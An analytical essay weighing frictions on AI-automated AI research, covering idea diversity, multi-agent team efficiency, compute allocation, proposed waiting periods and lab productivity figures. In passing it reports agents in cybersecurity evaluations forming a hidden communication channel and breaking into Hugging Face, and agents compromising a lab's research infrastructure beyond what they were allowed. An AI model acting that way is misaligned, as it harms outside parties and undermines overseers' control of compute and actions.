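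In its best-known example, the paper reports that answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found one dominant idea with a long tail of rarer ones. Of 750 answers, 80.5 percent used a river, while the rarer metaphors included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher.

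Schaeffer and colleagues also criticized how the original paper measured similarity. Between 20 and 32 percent of answers that expressed different ideas still counted as near-matches because they answered the same request in a similar style. The original paper's pairs counted as near-matches two or three times as often, so some real sameness remains. But nobody collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer's team could raise the measured diversity just by changing the prompt.

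A long tail of ideas would help a laboratory with ten thousand agents, because an idea that occurs to one agent in a thousand would turn up about ten times. The laboratory would then have to find it among thousands of copies of the obvious idea and recognise that it was worth testing, which takes research taste. Metaphors aren't research proposals, but *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports both difficulties in the model developers' own work. AI greatly increased the amount of research they could do, but most of its proposals were variations on a theme, and the models struggled to decide which early findings deserved a larger test.

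*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) identifies the same weakness in agents that keep a change only when a score improves. Without outside direction, they tend to settle into small refinements of whatever currently works best. To counter this, the project stores a version of one researcher's taste, which the agents consult whenever they have to choose a direction. If this works well, any number of agents could draw on a few people's intuition without waiting for those people to answer every question, though they would still depend on that intuition.

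Copies of a model also differ more over long runs than their single answers suggest. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) found that independent runs of a research agent often got stuck at quite different scores. Its method therefore periodically splits one agent into several branches, each with the same files but an empty conversation, and later continues from the branch with the highest score. Across thirteen long research and engineering tasks, this consistently beat a single uninterrupted agent with the same compute. The branches all used the same model, so parallel work can help even when agents share one "distribution of solutions", as Lambert puts it.

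### Do teams beat single agents at equal compute?

A team of agents usually uses far more compute than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each team member had fewer steps. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks.

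The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9 percent and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. In a planning task set in Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8 percent and agents working separately scored 17.0, a relative drop of 70 percent. Every kind of team also did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software.

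The planning logs show how a team can create unnecessary work. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and made the wall in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Financial research, by contrast, has parts that agents can investigate at the same time.

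Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of a task. That could become a problem as models improve, although a laboratory would presumably save its largest teams for problems that one agent can't solve. The 70 percent drop also comes from a harsh test of parallel work, because the system joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

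Voting matters because it is the cheapest way to use many copies. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine studies with 516 team configurations. Several of these studies had compared a whole team with a single model's one attempt. Against baselines that also sampled several answers or had a matched budget, the teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74 percent of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this isn't a representative sample of the field.

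Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test, in which five copies of a small Llama model debated multiple-choice questions over three rounds. They got 56.7 percent right, using 19,571 tokens (fragments of text) per question. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1 percent right, using 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the noise, but the debate used 40 percent more tokens. Debating also made the copies more alike. All five ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate answers.

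Other controlled studies mostly find small differences:

- Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens. Single agents matched or beat teams across three model families. Teams became competitive when a single agent made poor use of a long context, or when they got more compute.
- Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, optimised a planner, an executor and a critic on simulated household tasks. The team succeeded 76.9 percent of the time and a single agent 75.4, which is no meaningful difference, and the team made 1.8 times as many model calls. All three roles used the same small model.
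- *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found a modest advantage for teams. At comparable compute, debate beat repeated sampling by 1.3 points, and a system in which models combine each other's answers beat it by 2.7.

Most of this evidence comes from questions where every agent sees the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that agents in that situation can't add information by talking, although the extra computation may still help. Communication can help more when agents have different evidence, when an outside test can separate good changes from bad ones, or when different models make different mistakes. AI research often meets the first two conditions, because each agent can run its own experiment and report a measured result. So these studies probably understate what a well-organised research team could do.

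*WybeCoder* (2026) is closer to that situation. Its agents write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct, and they split each job into subgoals. With GPT-5, giving extra compute to one team worked better than starting a second copy of the team, up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, this held only up to about 22 calls.

Still, free conversation among ten thousand agents would be absurdly expensive. PACE gives a formula for how many single answers would cost as much as one debate, where K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds and r is the share of a single answer's token bill that goes on the answer instead of the prompt:

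$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

The second term is the compute spent reading everyone else's messages, and it grows with the square of the team's size. If r is 0.5, five agents debating for three rounds use as much compute as 35 single answers. Ten thousand agents debating for two rounds would use as much as about 50 million answers. Large teams therefore need a structure that limits which agents read each other's messages. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in a system that builds applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose as the team grew further.

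### What if agents assign the work?

Lambert's example of 300–400 daily tasks assumes that a person has to think of them all. If agents gave tasks to other agents, the burden on people would shrink the most. Accidental duplication should also shrink, because a coordinator can avoid giving two agents the same job, which is why *Stateless Language Agents* adds an advisor agent. But coordination would take more of the agents' effort, since coordinators have to write assignments and check the results.

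That checking can be worth the effort. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work mistakes caused as they spread through a team of agents. The multiplier was 17.2 when agents worked separately and 4.4 when they had a coordinator. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Agents can organise themselves on a large scale, sometimes when nobody wants them to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a hidden way to communicate and used it to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had given each agent its own task, but within days, as Asaria and colleagues recount, one agent had taken a key role in assigning tasks and the others had split into separate workstreams.

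Asaria and colleagues have built a deliberate version for research, with about ten thousand agents. A few hundred act as principal investigators, who propose projects and direct groups of roughly a hundred agents. A human "mayor" sets the budget and publishes calls for proposals but doesn't assign tasks. The investigators submitted about 150 proposals, AI judges scored them, and a few tens became projects. No person had to do anything between the opening of a call and the first reports.

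The mayor's first request was simply to improve the pretraining of language models. One group of agents reported that enlarging a small trained model, instead of starting from scratch, reached the same quality with about 30 percent less compute. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree. If the saving holds up, the agents would have produced a useful research result without anyone telling them what to study.

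This addresses the problem of thinking up hundreds of tasks well, but the problem of intuition less well. The investigators were free to propose anything, but their work converged on that one technique, and the mayor wrote each later call after reading their papers. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with unorganised agents at equal compute, but they cite a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with investigators, reviews and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents on the same budget.

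Losses from coordination may also shrink with training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will rely more on teams as tasks get longer, because parallel work will save too much time to ignore. Most of the studies above used off-the-shelf models and organized them into teams through prompts, so their results are a poor guide to models trained to delegate.

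### What did ten thousand agents do for Navier–Stokes?

In September 2026, OpenAI used a system of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on such systems, Patel (2026) calculates that one person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to produce that much thought. Patel was surprised that splitting up the work hadn't been a bigger disadvantage.

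Brown said that a team is less efficient than one agent, because no member has the whole context. The team's advantage is speed. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, one agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century. Even if 99 percent of the team's effort had been wasted, it would have done a year of one agent's work in under four days. Studies at equal compute measure efficiency, not speed, and a laboratory in a hurry may care more about speed. Brown admitted that there isn't yet good science on teams of this size.

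The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents solve many problems faster but add much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. He acknowledges that the data are thin. Navier–Stokes looks like a counterexample, since it was about as hard as problems get, but Brown said that using many agents deserved at most 10 percent of the credit, according to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Xu Chao's (许超) Chinese summary of the interview. Brown mainly credited a very capable general model.

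In September, Lambert wrote that the interview had made him appreciate how much laboratories can speed up in the short term by running huge numbers of agents on important, measurable problems. He warned against confusing this speedup with recursive self-improvement. Running more copies of a model gives a fairly predictable gain, but it doesn't by itself make the model better or the next model easier to build.

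The distinction is sound, but it becomes less useful once a laboratory uses those agents for AI research. If they find a better training method, the next model will be better, and ten thousand copies of that model can look for the next method. Mass inference would then be part of the self-improvement loop. Lambert's conclusion that the loop won't accelerate still depends on some part of research being hard for the agents to speed up much.

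Lambert thinks understanding is the part of research that will speed up much less. He accepts that designing and testing experiments could soon be ten times as fast, but he doesn't expect people to form hypotheses or build intuition nearly that much faster. He adds that much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. By Amdahl's law, if experiments took up half of a researcher's time, doing them ten times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. But this assumes that people continue to do the other half.

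Brown sees a different limit, the wait for experimental results, which would remain even if agents took over the thinking. Ten thousand agents can make progress in mathematics without waiting for anything else, because the work is mostly thinking. But machine-learning researchers have to train models and see what happens, and they often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. In Xu's summary, Brown considers this the main bottleneck. He thinks even a threefold speedup in research would be enormous, though he doesn't rule out 50 percent or tenfold.

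## Do computing costs and company decisions slow the loop?

Lambert's third friction is that AI research needs expensive computers, and people decide who gets to use them. He writes at Interconnects that an AI company raises money, buys computing power, and earns revenue by serving customers, then has to repeat the cycle while also paying for research. Chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, and research leaders divide the rest among competing projects.

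In March, Lambert thought computing costs and company decisions would slow the loop only slightly, because the early gains from AI help are local optimisations that use less than $1 million of computing a day. He took these limits more seriously as an argument against a sudden takeoff. An AI running the whole research process on its own would need billions of dollars of computing power, and he thought companies were unlikely to set aside that much for it. By September, he was giving the limits more weight, calling resources and politics "a major factor" in building strong language models and one that AI can do much less to speed up.

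### Where the research chips go

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent went on the work that came before those runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that companies also pay for test runs, for generating synthetic data and for training models that they never release.

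The estimate is rough. The $5 billion comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a final run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the total, so the basic finding still holds.

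The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a bit less of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more between experiments and during debugging than during a final run.

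So Lambert is right that research depends on much more than clever ideas and fast coding. Even if agents write the code for an experiment in minutes, the laboratory still has to pay to run it. But the same figures suggest that a laboratory could save a lot by exploring more efficiently. If OpenAI had gotten the same results from half as much exploration, it would have freed $2.25 billion in 2024, over four times what it spent on final runs.

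### Can more thinking replace experiments?

More researchers, human or artificial, could plan their experiments better and waste fewer of them. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. They combine research compute K and research labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

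$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute. Labour can substitute for missing compute when σ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits research effort when σ is below 1. The table shows research effort as labour increases, with compute fixed at 1 and γ set to 0.5 for illustration.

| Research labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
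|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3,243 | 100 | 2.0 | 1 |

With σ at 2.58, ten thousand times the labour would greatly increase research effort. With σ at 0.5, it would at most double research effort, and with σ at 0, it would not increase it at all.

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies bought. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, put together from headcount estimates, financial statements, job postings, chip rental prices and Epoch AI's figures for training compute. In the simplest version, with H for the number of employees, w for their wage and r for the price of compute,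 σ is the slope in this equation:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The estimated slope, σ, was 2.58, so labour looked like a good substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models more than they need raw compute. Those experiments get more expensive as models grow, and their price rose faster than wages even though compute became cheaper per calculation. In this version σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

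Researchers could get around a shortage of compute by learning from small experiments. If they can trust a test at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but their conclusion still holds if that ratio stays fixed, because the number of tests researchers can run stops growing when compute does. To get past that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-size runs in the same proportion.

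Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error of a constant factor would not matter. (Epoch AI's estimate implies that research spending was roughly nine times training spending, if most of the "training" budget is counted as experiments.) But if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so some of its very close fit to the data is automatic.

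Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in all their robustness checks, but one check looks less reassuring. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the line between substitutes and complements but too close to distinguish from it.

Both of them later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests, which only the AI laboratories can run. Ideally, a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and measure how much progress each one made. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

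If the second estimate is closer to the truth, Lambert has understated how much limited compute would slow self-improvement. A shortage of experiments would then be enough to stop a software-driven explosion, however good the agents became at research, and leaders' decisions about dividing up the chips would hardly matter. If the first estimate is closer, clever agents can largely work around limited compute, and Lambert has to rely on people refusing to give them compute.

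### Gains that appear only at large scale

How much a good idea helps may also depend on compute. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain by removing a small modern model's improvements one at a time.

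Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain each, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would make a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for what Gundlach and colleagues didn't test brought the total to under 100, far below 22,000.

Scale explains much of the gap. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced the LSTM, and its advantage grows with the amount of compute. In the experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to about 77 times at the scale of 2017. They estimate that by 2023 even an early transformer with a poor balance of model size and data would have been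 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Correcting that balance by training on more data for a model's size multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain they could reconstruct.

Much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may be one big discovery whose benefits grew each year because companies kept buying chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. As these models get bigger, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Someone using the LSTM comparison would report rapid algorithmic progress even in years without a new discovery.

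This is a problem for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Old ideas would stop becoming more valuable, and new ones of the same kind would be hard to spot, because a change that helps a great deal at full size might look ordinary or even harmful in a small test. An agent that keeps only the edits that help a tiny model would discard it. Forecasts that extrapolate from past algorithmic progress to a world of constant compute therefore risk attributing some of the gains from chips to ideas.

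This argument has limits. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the figures for 2017 and 2023 extrapolate far beyond that size. Gundlach and colleagues studied only pretraining, and only up to 2023. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it also made models more expensive to run. Some small-scale discoveries also remain useful in larger models. The choice of optimiser, for instance, seemed to give about the same advantage at every size they tried, which is consistent with the success of Muon, the optimiser that began in a contest on tiny models.

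### Would fast progress pay for its own chips?

Lambert had already argued in an April 2025 essay that laboratories wouldn't let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars of compute when compute was so scarce. In his comment under that essay, Greenblatt found this hard to believe if the AI researchers were making extremely fast progress. He argued that their discoveries would make models cheaper to run, saving more money than the research cost. He said the cost of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, depending on the task.

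Suppose serving a company's customer requests would cost $10 billion a year at January's prices. If costs fall ninefold over the year at a steady rate, the company pays about $4 billion. If AI researchers double the pace, so that costs fall 81-fold, it pays about $2.2 billion. The company could therefore spend up to $1.8 billion on the extra research and recover the money within the year, without counting anything it earned from better models. Greenblatt doesn't expect cheaper inference to be the largest return.

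The example favors him in one respect because it attributes the whole fall in cost to researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a yearly fall of 9 to 900 times, but they attribute part of it to better hardware.

Later results from OpenAI offer a small test of Greenblatt's argument. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6 Sol to make its own models cheaper to run. The model rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chips, and this and related work cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for the main one to check, which made generating text over 15 percent more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a given amount of computing now does about 1.4 times as much.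 A ninefold fall in a year would take about six rounds of gains that size.

That's a significant amount of money for a company with OpenAI's bills, so part of the argument already holds. But OpenAI also writes that demand is growing faster than capacity, and it plans to pass the gains on to customers as cheaper and more widely available AI. Chips freed from serving one customer can serve another, and they go to research only if someone decides to use them that way.

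Leaders' decisions also depend on how much the agents discover. If the discoveries stay small, rationing the agents' compute is sensible, and the third friction adds to the first two. If they become large, the competition for revenue that Lambert describes would give leaders a strong reason to fund more of this work. Greenblatt accepts that companies would already be putting more of their compute into research if the returns were very high, but he doesn't think we can infer much from that about what they'll do once AI can do all of the research.

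There are signs that leaders will move compute quickly when they think agents are useful. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published on 9 July, the share of research compute used to run coding agents internally grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent, and OpenAI didn't disclose where it ended up. The company cautions that figures like this measure adoption, not research progress. Still, OpenAI seems to have made the change without years of internal politics.

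Lambert's claim, though, was that laboratories wouldn't give agents billions of dollars' worth of chips for experiments of their own, and most of these agents work for human researchers who tell them what to do. Coding agents also take up chips in the research budget that could otherwise run experiments. If experiments are the scarce input, a laboratory could run too many agents.

More recently, Lambert has doubted that the leading laboratories can keep spending a constant share of their growing compute on research, especially as they prepare to go public and investors look harder at basic economics. That share was high at OpenAI in 2024, when research and development accounted for nearly three quarters of the company's own spending on compute, against $1.8 billion for serving users, according to Epoch AI.

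Spending on research compute can grow even as its share of the total compute budget falls. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 compute commitment at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At that rate, the research share would have to fall by two-thirds in a single year before spending on research compute stopped rising. So Lambert's doubt is a reason to expect slower growth in experiments rather than a halt.

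The overall growth in computing capacity is less secure. Cunningham and colleagues note that revenue at AI companies has risen about threefold a year, but that outside investors still fund most of the laboratories' spending. A laboratory's budget therefore depends on what investors expect, and a disappointing year could shrink it. Epoch AI also argues that scaling can continue only if the world builds computing capacity faster than it does now, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If capacity grew more slowly, the laboratories would have fewer new chips for experiments and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, would also get less out of the ideas they already had.

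### When OpenAI restricted its newest model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders made the kind of decision Lambert has in mind, though for safety rather than financial reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and brought the service back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and most of the compute that Astra, the newest class of model, received in that period went to runs that mainly tested the new safeguards.

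A second restriction followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Researchers could then run it only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of that loss. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2 percent.

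So leaders can redirect research within days, as Lambert would expect, but researchers found other uses for the chips almost at once. OpenAI lost some work on its best model because of the decision, but very little activity overall. An intelligence explosion depends on the work on the best model, because each new system has to help build the next. A week of data on one kind of training isn't enough to show how much that loss slowed OpenAI down, and some of the work on older models may have been useful for Astra later.

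The episode also weakens an assumption behind the friction Lambert describes, that people stay in charge of the computers. The agents that set off the July shutdown had got into systems that OpenAI hadn't meant them to control. That's very different from taking over billions of dollars' worth of chips, and OpenAI did shut the service down. But a company has to maintain human control over its compute, and this gets harder as the agents improve.

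### A compulsory wait

Governments could turn this kind of decision into a rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. The proposal also includes outside testing and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A wait like this would matter more the faster progress was. If a new generation takes nine months, an extra 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle by between a fifth and a third. If AI cut those nine months to one, the same wait would make the cycle three or four times as long. Even if all the other work took no time, a laboratory could switch to a stronger model only about six times a year with a 60-day wait, or four times with a 90-day wait. Budget fights tend to matter less when progress is fast, because leaders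 then have a reason to stop fighting and spend.

The limit would apply to the number of handovers but not the size of each improvement, so a few very large jumps could still add up to a fast takeoff. Much would also depend on what counts as "much stronger". Chan and colleagues mention that developers might avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, and a series of small upgrades might also avoid a waiting period. In the meantime, the laboratory would presumably use its chips for other work, as OpenAI did in August.

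The wait is only a proposal for now. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of pacing automated research, but they warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

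## How much does AI already speed up research inside the laboratories?

If Lambert is right that friction wastes most of what AI adds to research, activity inside the laboratories should be growing much faster than progress. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough figures in 2026 for a rough check. Most measure activity, such as how long agents run, how much code they write and how many experiments people launch. Progress, meaning better models arriving sooner, is harder to measure, and the laboratories have published less about it.

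### Agents at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference compute a day, and one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000, according to the report OpenAI published on 6 September. These figures are based on what an outside customer would pay, so they probably overstate OpenAI's own cost. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

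Until June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, including time run by agents that other agents started. The ratio measures running time, so it doesn't show that the agents did three people's work. An agent that runs for eight hours adds one workday to the count, whether it finishes a week's work or runs an experiment nobody needed.

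The number of experiments per active experimenter is a closer measure of progress, since Lambert treats experimentation as the basic unit of progress in AI. In August that number was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that time, and the company doesn't separate its effect from that of agents. With twice the chips, researchers could run twice as many experiments without help from agents, so the August high fits Lambert's account and his opponents' equally well.

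People still have to steer the agents. In the six months before the report, someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, using Epoch AI's list, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

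Both findings fit Lambert's view that research still depends on a few people's judgement. The planning finding is weaker support than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens and a decision takes very few of them. A research director probably also writes a tiny share of a laboratory's words, despite making many of its important decisions.

Another finding counts against the idea that friction is permanent. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got good at this troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell. Waiting for a busy colleague delays research, and the agents seem to have removed a good part of that delay.

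OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in October 2025 that the company would have one by September 2026, according to The Information. Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

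Lambert had already conceded most of this in March. Under OpenAI's definition, people decide which tasks are worth doing. The company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be a much harder test of his argument.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to an October securities filing, reported by Infobae that month, Claude's share of code contributions was over 90 percent in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

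The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. When an earlier claim of 90 percent was in dispute, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50 percent of merged lines. It was probably closer to 90 percent counting all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away. The 80 percent figure for May also counts only merged lines, so the increase from about 50 percent is real.

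Favaro and Clark write that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 45-fold figure must overstate it far more. If the two are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, and none of the evidence about Anthropic's models suggests that research sped up as much. People probably started letting agents write a lot of code they would never have bothered with before.

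A third measure tries to cover all of the work of building models, not only the code. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduced an index of how much of this work AI does. Claude "led" about 26 percent of it in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the rating:

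1. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
2. Claude investigated how people carried out each type of task and how much AI took part.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated each one on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement).

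AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it reached AL5. At AL4, which seems to be what Anthropic means by "leading", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

Claude therefore both did the work and judged it. The index also doesn't show whether the 26 percent included the work that limits the pace. By Amdahl's law, doing that 26 percent instantly would make the whole job only 1.35 times as fast if nothing else changed. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest.

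The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is harder to reconcile with Lambert's view than the 26 percent itself. He expects AI to take over routine research but human creativity to keep driving progress for years. If the figure kept rising at close to this rate, AI would soon have to lead tasks that he thinks it can't lead.

Claude's most impressive results, though, are on tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Favaro and Clark warn that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and are not a measure of how much faster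 real training gets.

In another experiment, agents tried to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap that the supervised model closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours in total. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Lambert's first friction would lead us to expect this pattern of an excellent score on the chosen measure and much less benefit to the real product.

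Anthropic has also run into bottlenecks. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law here, as Lambert does. In response, the company now has Claude review every proposed change too. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website, which would relieve the human reviewers a little but fall far short of replacing them.

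### How much research does eight times the code buy?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert code into research. Kwa (2026) starts with a standard economic formula in which β is the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI, M is the increase in code and U is the increase in the researcher's total output:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. This assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code and that the new code is as valuable per line as the old. Relaxing the second assumption lowers the result:

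| Assumption about the new code | Researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Each line is as valuable as before | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.3–2.7 times |
| The same, and AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8–2.1 times |

Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, though other people at METR disagree with the model.

Kwa's calculation also contains an argument against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which code is useless without a matching amount of thinking, reading and discussion. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the time they spent on everything else, so they could use only twice as much code. Researchers at Anthropic produced eight times as much, so either the rest of the job isn't such a strict bottleneck or they are producing code they don't need.

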